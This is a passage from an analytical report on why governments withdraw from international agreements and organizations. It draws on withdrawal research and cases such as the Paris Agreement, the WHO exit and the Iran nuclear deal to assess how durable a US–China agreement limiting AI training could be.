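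Electoral rules affect how opponents of an agreement gain power. Proportional representation makes it easier for a new party to enter parliament, but the party then usually needs coalition partners, who can block its demands. Under majority voting, new parties struggle, so an ambitious politician may do better by taking over an existing one, as Donald Trump did with the Republicans. This is harder than entering parliament with a new party under proportional representation, but a politician who succeeds has fewer partners to satisfy.

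Austria's Freedom Party shows that coalition partners do not always block such demands. De Vries and colleagues cite it as a party whose hostility to the EU had little effect because its partners were more pro-European. Yet the same party persuaded its senior partner to reject the migration compact. The most likely reason is that leaving the EU would have been a huge economic risk for Austria, while rejecting the compact required only an announcement.

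Referendums take the decision away from the coalition partners and give it to voters. Between 1972 and 2019 there were 84 referendums on international cooperation, about two-thirds of them on European integration. Voters have opposed cooperation in roughly half of those held since 2010. In 2005, French voters and then 61.5% of Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution, and the EU abandoned it. Britain held its referendum on EU membership partly because the anti-EU UK Independence Party had won the country's 2014 European Parliament elections, in which voters felt they had little to lose.

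A vote can also strengthen an agreement. Swiss voters rejected UN membership by 76% in 1986 and approved it by 54.6% in 2002, and the dispute then died down. Opponents could hardly claim that an elite had imposed membership on the country. The Swiss case is an argument for letting the public decide on an AI agreement, though supporters would have to accept that they might lose.

A government that has decided to leave an agreement may lack the power to do so alone. A South African court stopped the government from leaving the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the plan collapsed (Mattes 2023, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*). Officials can also slow a leader down. Rodrigo Duterte wanted to move the Philippines away from the United States, but little changed, partly because the bureaucracy was used to the alliance. Leaders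 who want to abandon a nonbinding agreement seldom face such obstacles.

### Does a new leader break old commitments?

The best evidence on changes of leadership comes from military alliances. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) found that states kept their alliance commitments in wartime about 75% of the time.

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) examined alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. It found that in nondemocracies, an alliance was more likely to end before its scheduled date when a new leader depended on different groups in society than the previous leader had. It found no such effect in democracies.

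*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the work on alliances to other kinds of foreign policy. Democracies were also generally steadier than nondemocracies in their UN votes and their use of economic sanctions. On trade, however, both tended to change course when a leader with different supporters took over. The people who gain or lose from trade policy know that they do. If limits on AI came to affect jobs and profits as visibly as tariffs do, the findings on trade might be a better guide than those on alliances.

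Mattes gives two reasons why policy in democracies is generally steady. First, a democratic leader needs support from a large share of the population, so successive leaders usually depend on some of the same voters, who want some of the same policies. Second, legislatures, courts and officials can restrain a leader who still wants to change course. Mattes worries that polarization and the erosion of democratic institutions could weaken both. A president whose supporters mainly want the last president's work undone has a reason to leave an agreement whatever its terms.

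Other studies find that changes of leadership do matter. Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015), in *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001*, studied 143 troop contributions to joint military operations by states that did not lead them. Countries pulled out early in 19 cases, and a change of leader raised the likelihood of early withdrawal by about 10%. They also cite Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), who found that regular changes of leadership make democracies less reliable allies.

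The results of Pilster and colleagues do not flatly contradict those of Leeds and colleagues. The troop study counted any change of leader, even when the new leader had the same supporters as the old one, and only two of its cases involved a democracy that changed its governing coalition and then withdrew. Bringing soldiers home is also simpler than ending an alliance. In 2004 José Zapatero withdrew Spain's 1,300 soldiers from Iraq less than two months after winning an election on a promise to do so. An AI agreement that a president could leave by giving an order would be more like the Spanish deployment than like a long-standing alliance.

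For an agreement between the United States and China, the alliance findings are mildly reassuring about the United States, where power often changes hands, and less reassuring about China. Leadership changes in China are rare, but one could bring in people with different backers and few institutions to restrain them.

### When does leaving pay?

A simple rule brings these influences together. A government leaves when:

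**domestic gain from leaving > lost benefits of membership + exit cost**

The domestic gain is the support a government expects to win by leaving, including votes it would otherwise lose to a rival. The benefits of membership are what the agreement provides, such as the other side's restraint and access to inspection results. The exit cost covers only the additional damage from leaving, such as tariffs, a worse reputation or the anger of domestic supporters, so that lost benefits aren't counted twice. All three are measured by their value to the leader, so a withdrawal can harm the country and still make political sense.

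Suppose a leader converts all three into percentage points of the vote at the next election. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Domestic gain | Lost benefits | Exit cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government that signed the agreement | 2 | 5 | 3 | Stays (2 < 8) |
| A new government that campaigned against it | 7 | 5 | 3 | Stays (7 < 8) |
| The new government, if other states forgive it easily | 7 | 5 | 1 | Leaves (7 > 6) |
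| The new government, if the other pivotal state seems about to leave | 7 | 1 | 3 | Leaves (7 > 4) |

In the second row, the new government would not join if it were deciding today, because staying out is worth 7 points and membership only 5. It remains a member because the act of leaving would itself lose it points. Leeds and Savun (2006) argue in *Premature Alliance Termination* that leaders may likewise keep an alliance they would no longer sign. They argue that negotiators can make leaving less attractive by linking an alliance to cooperation on other subjects, building expensive joint institutions, or using a formal treaty.

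The third row reflects an argument by Pilster and colleagues that foreign allies and domestic backers may be more forgiving of a leader who ends a commitment someone else made. An election can therefore both raise the gain from leaving and reduce the penalty for it.

The last row shows how contagion works between two pivotal states. Much of each state's benefit from a limit on training comes from the other's restraint. If one expects the other to leave, most of that benefit disappears, and a domestic gain from leaving that was too small to justify withdrawal last year may now be large enough. Even a false rumor of withdrawal could have this effect.

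How much a state loses by leaving depends partly on the remaining members, who face what De Vries and colleagues call an accommodation dilemma. If they make concessions to a state that threatens to leave, others may try the same threat. If they refuse, they lose the benefits of that state's cooperation and give its politicians new evidence that the institution bullies its members. The case for refusing is stronger when other states are more likely to copy the threat.

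Refusing to renegotiate works best against a state that needs the institution more than the other members need that state. In 2015 Greek voters rejected the terms of a bailout in a referendum. The other euro countries told Greece to accept more austerity or give up the currency, and the Greek government accepted the austerity because most Greeks wanted to keep the euro. The other parties to an AI agreement could not give a pivotal state the same ultimatum, because the agreement would not survive that state's exit.

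The rule is only an approximation. Leaders often misjudge how voters will react, and some would withdraw out of conviction even if it hurt them politically. The rule also doesn't cover the option of staying in the agreement and cheating.

### How small risks compound

A government that is unlikely to leave in any given year may still leave eventually. Suppose an agreement fails if either of two pivotal states leaves, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaving every year. The chance that both stay through the first year is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The chance that both stay for 20 years is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%, because each state could leave in any of the 20 years. If each state's annual risk is 1%, the 20-year chance is 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 67%.

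A 5% annual risk of withdrawal adds up to nearly one chance in five over a four-year presidential term. That is not an extreme assumption for a country where one of the two main parties opposes the agreement. For the agreement to have a 90% chance of lasting 20 years, each state's risk would have to be about 0.25% a year.

These calculations assume that the risk stays constant, that the two states decide independently, and that a single departure ends the agreement for good. Changing these assumptions changes the results considerably.

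| Annual risk of leaving | Chance that both stay for 20 years |
|---|---|
| 5% for each state | 13% |
| 1% for each state | 67% |
| 5% for one state and 1% for the other | 29% |
| 5% for each at first, falling by a tenth every year | 41% |
| 5% for each for ten years, then 8% after smaller members leave | 7% |
| 5% for each, but both always leave in the same year | 36% |

Contagion makes the agreement more likely to fail when one state's departure raises the risk for states that would otherwise have stayed, as in the second-to-last row. In the final row, however, each state's own risk remains 5% and their departures merely coincide, so there are fewer separate occasions on which the agreement can fail. With only two pivotal states, contagion after the first departure doesn't change the calculation, because the agreement has already failed, but it would still make the agreement harder to repair.

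There is some evidence that the risk of withdrawal falls over time. Pilster and colleagues found that states were less likely to withdraw from a military operation the longer they had taken part. Habit and sunk investment could explain this, but it could also be that the least committed states left early, in which case the risk for the others may never have fallen. For AI agreements, the risk might even rise if more capable systems made leaving more tempting.

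The results change most if states can return. Suppose a state that has left has a 25% chance of rejoining each year, for an average absence of four years. If each member has a 5% annual risk of leaving, the chance that both states are members at the end of year 20 is about 69%, although the chance that neither has ever left is still 13%. The 69% figure is more relevant for incident reporting, and the 13% figure for a limit on training.

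The annual risk that a state will leave an AI agreement is unknown, but alliances between two states allow a rough comparison because they also end when either state leaves. Leeds and Savun studied 304 such alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. By the end of 2001, 260 of them had ended, after an average of 9.3 years, and 105 had ended because a member broke the terms. The annual risk of a member breaking the terms was therefore at most a little over 4% for each pair, or roughly 2% for each state. At that rate, the chance that neither of two pivotal states would break an agreement within 20 years is about 40%.

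## How often do states leave, and is populism the cause?

Alliances are only a small part of international cooperation. States also belong to hundreds of organizations for matters such as trade, health and fishing, and they rarely leave them. Researchers mostly attribute departures to disagreements with other members. The evidence that populism causes them is weaker, though the data in the main statistical test end in 2014, before Britain voted to leave the EU and Donald Trump first took office.

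### Counting departures

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, searched news reports and archives for every exit from an international organization since 1914. Their data cover 534 organizations, each with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They found 488 exits, about a fifth of which were suspensions, such as the UN World Tourism Organization's suspension of Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The other 387 were withdrawals, counted through 2022, an average of three to four a year worldwide. The rate has not risen in recent years.

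Very few memberships end in withdrawal. Weyrauch (2021), in *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, notes that earlier statistical tests used up to about 420,000 observations, each covering one state's membership of one organization in one year. Even if those observations included all 387 withdrawals, the annual risk for an average membership would be below 0.1%. Two pivotal states would have a 90% chance of both staying for 20 years if each had an annual risk of 0.25%, so the average risk is lower than it would need to be. But most memberships require little of states and attract little attention, which would not be true of a limit on training AI.

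States also rarely withdraw from treaties. In *Damaged Relations* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2023), Schmidt used the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's public treaty register, to count 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties and 1,430 withdrawals from 1945 to 2010. Only 572 of the withdrawals, about one for every 130 ratifications, were unilateral, meaning that one state left while others remained bound.

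A great power may leave much more often than these averages suggest. Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 occasions between 1945 and 2024 on which the United States ended its support for an international agreement or organization, or about two a year. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) finds only 12 US withdrawals between 1919 and 2011. The periods differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas leave out agreements without a secretariat and a regular membership, such as the Iran nuclear deal. Their definition would also exclude most of the 66 bodies that the United States said in January 2026 it would leave, because only a handful are formal organizations to which it belongs.

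The withdrawal counts for organizations and treaties also omit several ways an agreement can fail. They exclude the states that turned against the migration compact, because it is not a treaty and has no formal membership to give up. They also exclude states that refuse to join a treaty and states that stay in one but cheat. The low rate of withdrawal is therefore good evidence that states rarely renounce legal commitments openly, but not that they keep them.

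Threats to leave are much more common than departures. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas calculate that states carry out only about 10% of their threats. In 2018, for example, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. The other members agreed to terms that lowered US costs, and Trump canceled the withdrawal before the notice period ended. Most organizations have a notice period of six months to a year, which gives members time to strike such a deal. If one of two pivotal states in an AI agreement threatened to leave, though, the other could leave first, even if the threat was a bluff.

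### Disagreement, decline and populism

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tactic. A government that dislikes an organization's policies, leaders or fees first tries to change them from inside. If the other members want something different and outvote it, it may threaten to leave. States are therefore more likely to withdraw when their preferences have moved away from the other members'. States whose power is declining are also more likely to withdraw, because they will have less leverage later, while a rising state has reason to wait for better terms. In an AI agreement, a country that saw its technical lead shrinking might likewise demand new terms early.

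Disagreement with fellow members only partly explains why states leave. Weyrauch points out that very many states disagree and stay anyway. He argues that a government must also overcome domestic opposition to withdrawal, above all from its coalition partners. However, scholars disagree about whether coalitions make foreign policy more cautious or more extreme.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between withdrawal and either populism or nationalism. Populist and nationalist governments are much more common than withdrawals, and many never withdraw from anything. Heinkelmann-Wild finds that the United States has a long record of withdrawals, and not only under presidents who prefer to act alone.

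This finding is limited because the main test covered nationalism, which overlaps with populism but is not the same thing, and used data from 1975 to 2014. The result also depends on how researchers measure nationalism. Measures taken from party platforms, which parties write before any withdrawal, show no statistically significant link between nationalism and withdrawal. In a later test that used experts' ratings of how far governments relied on nationalist appeals, nationalism mattered about as much as disagreement with other members. But experts make these ratings afterward and may call a government nationalist partly because it left an organization. Platforms can understate nationalism, since a leader can be far more nationalist than the party's official program.

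Another problem is that populism may cause exits by creating disagreement with the organization. Suppose a populist party wins an election, changes the country's position on climate policy and then leaves a climate organization. A statistical model that includes both populism and disagreement may attribute the exit to the new position, even though the election led to that position. In that case, finding no separate effect of populism would give the other members little reassurance.

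Populist governments can also weaken an organization without leaving it. *Beyond Exit* compares Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary with the first Trump administration and finds that both often criticized international institutions, obstructed them or extorted concessions from them, but rarely left. Some of the hostility is for show. *How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations*, in the Journal of Politics, describes populist leaders who attack these bodies in public and cooperate with them in private.

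Populism can also have effects that are harder to see than withdrawal and could be serious for AI. Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024) found that populist leaders are significantly less likely than others to give international organizations scientific information, and that the information they do provide is less accurate. An agreement that relied on governments to report AI incidents or test results could therefore lose much of its value even if no state left.

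Populists may also object less to cooperation they control. According to The Loop's *Trump and the unmaking of multilateralism*, populist governments tend to cut the aid they send through international bodies while keeping or increasing the aid they give directly. Such a government might accept a bilateral AI deal more readily than an international agency with the same rules.

Researchers still disagree about whether strong institutions provoke withdrawals. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement than other organizations, which would be encouraging for an AI agreement with inspectors. But their 2024 study also cites work by Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, who found more withdrawals from organizations with greater authority.

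### What a government gains and loses at home and abroad

Leaving an agreement can please a leader's supporters. The Fletcher Forum's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* cites polls in which 67% of Republicans supported leaving the Paris climate agreement and 80% of Democrats opposed leaving. The parties were almost as sharply divided over leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a US arms control agreement with Russia.

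The electoral reward for withdrawal seems modest. In an experiment just before the 2020 election, Americans chose between hypothetical presidential candidates with randomly assigned policies. Candidates who favored leaving imperfect international organizations did about 5% better among Republicans, but 6 to 10% worse among Democrats and 4 to 5% worse among independents. When asked directly, 65% of participants preferred to stay in such organizations. A president who needs independents would therefore gain little by campaigning on withdrawal in general, though a candidate in a Republican primary might gain more.

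Leaders also shape opinion by leaving agreements. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) describes a survey of Americans in early January 2025, shortly before Trump took the country out of the Paris Agreement for the second time. Participants who read that experts expected a withdrawal supported the agreement less than those who read that the country would probably stay or that the outcome was uncertain. When the researchers questioned some of the participants again after the announcement, Republican support was 9.3 percentage points lower than before. This second comparison had no control group, so other news may have contributed. Still, a successor who wants to rejoin may face more opposition than before the withdrawal.

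Internationally, leaving a treaty mainly harms a state's relations with the remaining members. Schmidt studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally. He compared the remaining members with similar states outside the treaty, before and after the exit. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer of the treaties that the departing state belonged to than they otherwise would have. The states outside the treaty did not change their behavior. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications out of 368.

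The effect varied considerably around this average. Members reacted more strongly to exits that attracted more public attention. When a state left a security or economic treaty, cooperation on other subjects declined too. Schmidt's data also include many exits from treaties of no political importance, which lower the average. Leaving an AI agreement would probably have a larger effect than the 7.9% average, since the exit would be prominent and would affect both security and the economy.

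If leaving an agreement damages a state's relations only with fellow members, an AI agreement needs more members than its purpose strictly requires. If the United States or China left a pact between the two of them, it would anger only the other, which was already a rival. Adding Japan, India and the European countries would do little to limit training directly, but a state considering leaving would then risk its relations with many more countries.

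Governments that withdraw also lose some standing with investors and at the UN. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that investors and analysts saw a country as riskier after it left an international organization. The country was also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, though this doesn't affect the United States or China, which have permanent seats. The paper found little material loss after exits from economic organizations. One reason is that states tend to leave when they expect few consequences, so small average losses do not show that every exit would do little harm.

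### Do departures spread?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in earlier statistical work that contagion is one of the main drivers of withdrawal, with the risk rising after an important state leaves. This is consistent with their 2026 statement that one exit does not usually prompt others, because an exit can make further withdrawals more likely even if other states usually stay.

Even a large increase in a very small risk of exit produces few departures. As an invented example, suppose an organization has 50 remaining members, each with a 0.1% chance of leaving in a given year, and a powerful state's exit raises that chance tenfold to 1%. The chance that at least one more member leaves within the year rises from about 5% to 39%. Even with contagion this strong, most of the time no other member would leave that year.

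The clearest sequence began when Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which supports industry in poorer countries, in 2012. Eight states followed.

| Year | States that left UNIDO after Britain |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Lithuania |
| 2013 | New Zealand |
| 2014 | France, Portugal |
| 2015 | Belgium |
| 2016 | Denmark, Greece |
| 2017 | Slovakia |

Britain's example may have encouraged the eight to leave. But seven of them belonged to the EU, and they may have shared Britain's doubts about the organization or its wish to save money. UNIDO had suffered a bigger loss at the end of 1996, when the United States left and took a quarter of the budget with it. That time, UNIDO cut its staff and reorganized, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. Denmark, which left two decades later, promised additional money.

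Several states may also leave because they all object to the same decision. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to ban commercial whaling. Canada left that year, Iceland left in 1992, and Japan announced its exit in 2018 after many failed attempts to negotiate a change. Each had reason to dislike the ban regardless of what the others did. The commission survived with a more united membership, but Japan was free to resume commercial whaling.

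A painful exit can discourage other states from leaving. After Britain's long and difficult departure from the EU, public support for integration rose in other member states. A country that abandoned a limit on AI training might not have the same deterrent effect, because its companies could release more capable models within months, while any damage to its reputation would take years to show. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas are generally reassuring about the risk that one exit leads to others, but they make an exception for economically or politically powerful states, and every pivotal state in an AI agreement would be one.

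### How long do states stay away?

Many states that leave an organization eventually return. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put the share at 40% in their 2024 study and at about half in 2026. Some come back because the organization has reformed, and others because their own government has changed. South Africa, for instance, rejoined the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 1993 as apartheid was ending.

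The absences can be very long. The United States had rejoined six of the 12 organizations that it left between 1919 and 2011.

| Organization | US announced exit | US returned | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
| Interpol | 1950 | 1958 | 8 |
| International Coffee Organization | 1993 | 2005 | 12 |
| International Exhibitions Bureau | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
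| UNESCO | 1983 | 2003 | 20 |
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | 1919 | 1971 | 52 |

The median gap is 14 years. The United States has since left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, a second time, in 2018, and rejoined in 2023. Its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026.

Absences this long matter a lot for an agreement that needs two particular states. If each has a 5% annual risk of leaving and stays away for 20 years on average, the chance that both are members at the end of year 20 is about 31%. If the average absence is four years, the chance is 69%.

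Past withdrawals may also be too optimistic a guide to the current US ones. Cottiero (2026), in *Five Questions on America’s Withdrawal from International Organizations*, argues that earlier administrations often left an organization to force reforms while still supporting the wider system. She sees the second Trump administration as hostile to international organizations in general. The administration has also cut State Department staff and closed whole offices, so a later president who wanted to rejoin would have fewer people with the necessary knowledge and contacts. Even if a future government rejoined quickly, other states would take longer to trust it.

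### Can an agreement survive the loss of a founder?

Most international organizations survive when a member leaves. In a 2024 study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. They counted an organization as dead if its membership fell below three states, it held no full meeting for ten years, or it closed its secretariat. They found that, on average, neither a withdrawal nor the number of states leaving clearly changed the risk of death in the following year.

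Founding members were an exception. When one withdrew, the organization's risk of ending was about five times as high, although the margin of error runs from about 1.4 to 20 times. Sometimes the exit was a symptom of a deeper problem. The end of the Cold War, for example, explains both why founders left the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and why it dissolved shortly afterward.

By contrast, organizations were less likely to die after an economically powerful state left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the loss can push the remaining members to make reforms or free them from an obstructive partner. Schmidt similarly finds that a withdrawal speeds up reform of the treaty concerned, though it slows reform of other treaties. But the estimate for powerful states is so extreme that it probably reflects the fact that no organizations died in the year immediately after such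 exits. Five of the 51 organizations that lost a powerful member eventually died.

These results provide little evidence about an agreement that depends on two founders. A pact between only the United States and China would not count as an organization in these data, which require at least three members. The researchers also excluded two small organizations because a withdrawal was practically the same event as the organization's death. That made sense for their question, but it removed the cases most like a two-power AI agreement.

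The commodity organizations that stayed in the data are a closer comparison, because they too depended on controlling most of a market. Australia, which mined 30% of the world's bauxite (aluminum ore), announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association, and the remaining producers dissolved it a few years later. The International Tin Council tried to keep tin prices up by limiting supply. The United States and Brazil, both founders, did not sign its renewed agreement in 1982. Producers outside the council kept selling, new technology reduced demand, and prices collapsed in 1985.

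The tin council formally existed for five years after it lost control of the price. An AI organization could likewise keep its headquarters and staff long after it lost the power to limit training.

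## Which other agreements were left in the name of sovereignty, and what followed?

In four prominent cases, a government turned against an agreement that earlier leaders had accepted: the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization (WHO), the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and the Istanbul Convention on violence against women. Donald Trump took the United States out of the first three. Turkey left the Istanbul Convention, and Latvia's parliament voted to leave it but then hesitated. Sovereignty was seldom the only argument for leaving, and it hardly featured in the case against the Iran deal.

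### Two exits from Paris

The 2015 Paris Agreement is a binding treaty, but each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and has no legal duty to meet it. Barack Obama brought the United States into it by executive agreement, without asking the Senate, so a later president could leave the same way, subject only to the treaty's rules on withdrawal.

A state cannot give notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement until three years after the agreement has entered into force for it, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. A state must therefore stay for at least four years, the length of a US presidential term. Trump announced the US exit on 1 June 2017, saying that he represented "Pittsburgh, not Paris". He called the decision a reassertion of American sovereignty, though much of his speech was about jobs and the supposedly easy terms for China and India. The agreement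 had entered into force on 4 November 2016, so he had to wait until 4 November 2019 to give notice. The United States ceased to be a party a year later, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was outside the agreement for only 107 days.

Governments had hurried to bring the agreement into force before the 2016 US election, and it entered into force four days before the vote. If it had done so eleven weeks later, after Trump's inauguration, the US withdrawal could not have taken effect during his first term.

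Trump could have left Paris faster by withdrawing from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which Paris rests, because a state that leaves the convention automatically leaves Paris too. The convention's own three-year bar on withdrawal had long since expired, so the United States could have been out of both by the middle of 2018. The Paris waiting rule delayed the US exit partly because the administration chose not to take this route.

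The rule also had little effect on what the United States did while it waited. Trump immediately stopped work on the US emissions target and ended payments to a fund for poorer countries, to which Obama had paid $1 billion of a pledged $3 billion. Neither commitment was legally binding. An AI treaty with a long minimum stay but voluntary limits on training would have the same weakness.

Trump ordered the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. The three-year bar on withdrawing did not delay this exit because it had expired in February 2024.

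No other party had left by then. In 2017 France, Germany and Italy ruled out renegotiating the agreement, and the other G20 members called it irreversible. Nicaragua and Syria joined later that year, Russia in 2019 and Turkey in 2021. Jair Bolsonaro had talked of taking Brazil out but never did. Trade was one reason for Brazil to stay, since Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not sign the European Union's planned trade deal with Brazil and its neighbors if Brazil left.

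This is encouraging evidence that one state's withdrawal does not lead others to leave, but the Paris Agreement requires little of its remaining members. A government that wants to do less can set a weak target and stay in. An agreement limiting AI training could not allow this.

### The WHO and the timing of notice

The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current year.

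Trump first gave notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization in July 2020, accusing it of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic and deferring to China. Biden canceled the withdrawal before it took effect. Trump ordered it again in January 2025, again complaining that the United States paid far more than China. The United States left a year later with about $260 million in dues unpaid. Congress had made payment of dues a condition of withdrawal, but this had little effect because the other members had no way to collect the money.

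| US exit | Announced | Formal notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, first | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| WHO, first | 29 May 2020 | 6 July 2020 | Never: canceled on 20 January 2021 |
| Paris, second | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| WHO, second | 20 January 2025 | 22 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |

Trump gave a year's notice of US withdrawal from the WHO in 2020, late in his term. The US remained a member because he lost the election before the year was up. In 2025 he gave notice within days of taking office, so the exits from the WHO and the Paris Agreement both took effect with three years of his term left. A one-year notice period gives voters a say only if an election falls within it. The administration also did not use the year to seek terms for staying.

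The remaining members agreed to raise their mandatory contributions by 20%, but still had to cut the WHO's planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Argentina announced its exit in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump's order. Javier Milei's government said it would not let an international body interfere with the country's sovereignty, and complained about the long lockdown its predecessor had imposed. Argentina seems to have followed the US example, though Milei was an ally of Trump and already shared many of these views. There was no general exodus in the year before the US departure took effect.

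### New health rules without Washington

The sovereignty objection was stronger against the WHO's rules than against membership in the organization. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, set out how governments report and respond to outbreaks. In 2024 members agreed to amend the regulations, partly to create a new level of alert for pandemics.

An amendment to the regulations binds every party that does not reject it by a deadline. This avoids waiting for nearly two hundred ratifications, but a country can acquire new obligations because its government did nothing. Opponents had a fair point about that procedure, though many also made false claims about what the amendments required. In July 2025 the US government rejected the amendments, arguing that they would interfere with its sovereign right to set health policy. Italy also rejected them, and they came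 into force for most other countries that September.

The same procedure could keep an AI treaty's training thresholds up to date. Critics would complain that foreigners were changing the rules without a vote, but a government that objected to one change could refuse it without leaving the treaty. The procedure would not help if the United States or China rejected a lower threshold, because the other would probably not accept it alone.

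Meanwhile, WHO members were negotiating a separate pandemic agreement. Trump pulled the United States out of the talks in January 2025, and the World Health Assembly adopted the text on 20 May. The WHO describes it as legally binding. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed and 11 abstained. The abstainers included Israel, Italy, Poland and Slovakia, which had also withheld support from the migration compact. Because opponents had claimed that the WHO would be able to impose lockdowns and vaccine mandates, the negotiators wrote into the text that the WHO's secretariat could not order either.

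Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the US departure may have helped the remaining members agree. The timing offers only modest support for this. The United States had taken part in most of the three years of talks, and the others have still not settled the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Under the annex, countries would share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data in return for access to the resulting vaccines and treatments.

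WHO members missed their original May 2026 target for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that the September round ended without consensus on which pathogens the system would cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, or how to oversee it. After a further round, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is ready, and 60 must then ratify it before it enters into force.

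So a large group of states can write a treaty after a powerful state leaves, but they still have more to do before it takes effect. This treaty will also be less useful without the United States, where many of the companies that would make the vaccines are based.

### What Iran did after the United States left

Iran made the 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons. It also agreed to keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and to accept close inspection. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

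The Obama administration treated the Iran nuclear deal as a political commitment. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the finished deal, but opponents in the Senate fell two votes short of the 60 they needed to force a final vote, and the deal took effect.

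Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The main complaints were about the deal's terms, which set limits that would expire after ten or fifteen years and did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. The UN's nuclear inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. No notice period applied, although the administration gave companies 90 or 180 days to end their business in Iran before the sanctions returned.

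The other five powers stayed in the Iran nuclear deal but could not replace the sanctions relief that the United States had withdrawn. The EU told European companies not to comply with the US sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel that avoided the dollar, but it completed only one transaction. Large companies left Iran because they had far more to lose in the American market.

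Iran kept to the limits for about a year, apparently hoping that Europe would make up for some of the lost trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits. Opponents of the deal had also gained strength in Iranian politics, and in December 2020 parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and restricting inspections if sanctions remained. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors estimated that it had about 440 kilograms of uranium at that level.

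The deal's 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment was not due to expire until 2031, so Iran reached 60% almost ten years before the deal would have allowed it. Critics can reply that the deal would only have postponed this enrichment, since its limits were temporary. No stricter agreement followed in Trump's first term, though he may have expected sanctions to force Iran into one.

Biden wanted to return to the deal and opened talks in April 2021. Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which Biden had no power to give. By then Iran's engineers had also gained experience with more advanced centrifuges, which no new agreement could undo. The talks failed, and in September 2025 the three European governments brought back the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted.

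Of the four cases, the Iran nuclear deal most resembles a limit on AI training, because each side's compliance depended on the other's. Its lapse was also hard to reverse, because Iran kept the nuclear material and skills it had gained, just as a state would keep any models it had trained.

### A decree in Turkey and a vote in Latvia

The Istanbul Convention is a binding treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. It requires governments to prevent violence against women, protect victims and prosecute offenders. In 2012, Turkey became the first country to ratify it, after a unanimous vote in parliament.

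President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan took Turkey out of the Istanbul Convention by decree in March 2021, without a vote. The government said that campaigners were using the treaty to normalize homosexuality. Son Dakika's *Toplumsal cinsiyet kavramına tepki gösteren Çekya, İstanbul Sözleşmesi'nden resmen çekildi* (2026) gives harm to traditional family values as the stated reason. The vice president also argued that Turkey should find solutions in its own traditions instead of imitating others, which is closer to a sovereignty objection. Opponents argued in court that a president could not cancel what parliament had approved, but they lost. The treaty had a short notice period, so the exit took effect on 1 July 2021.

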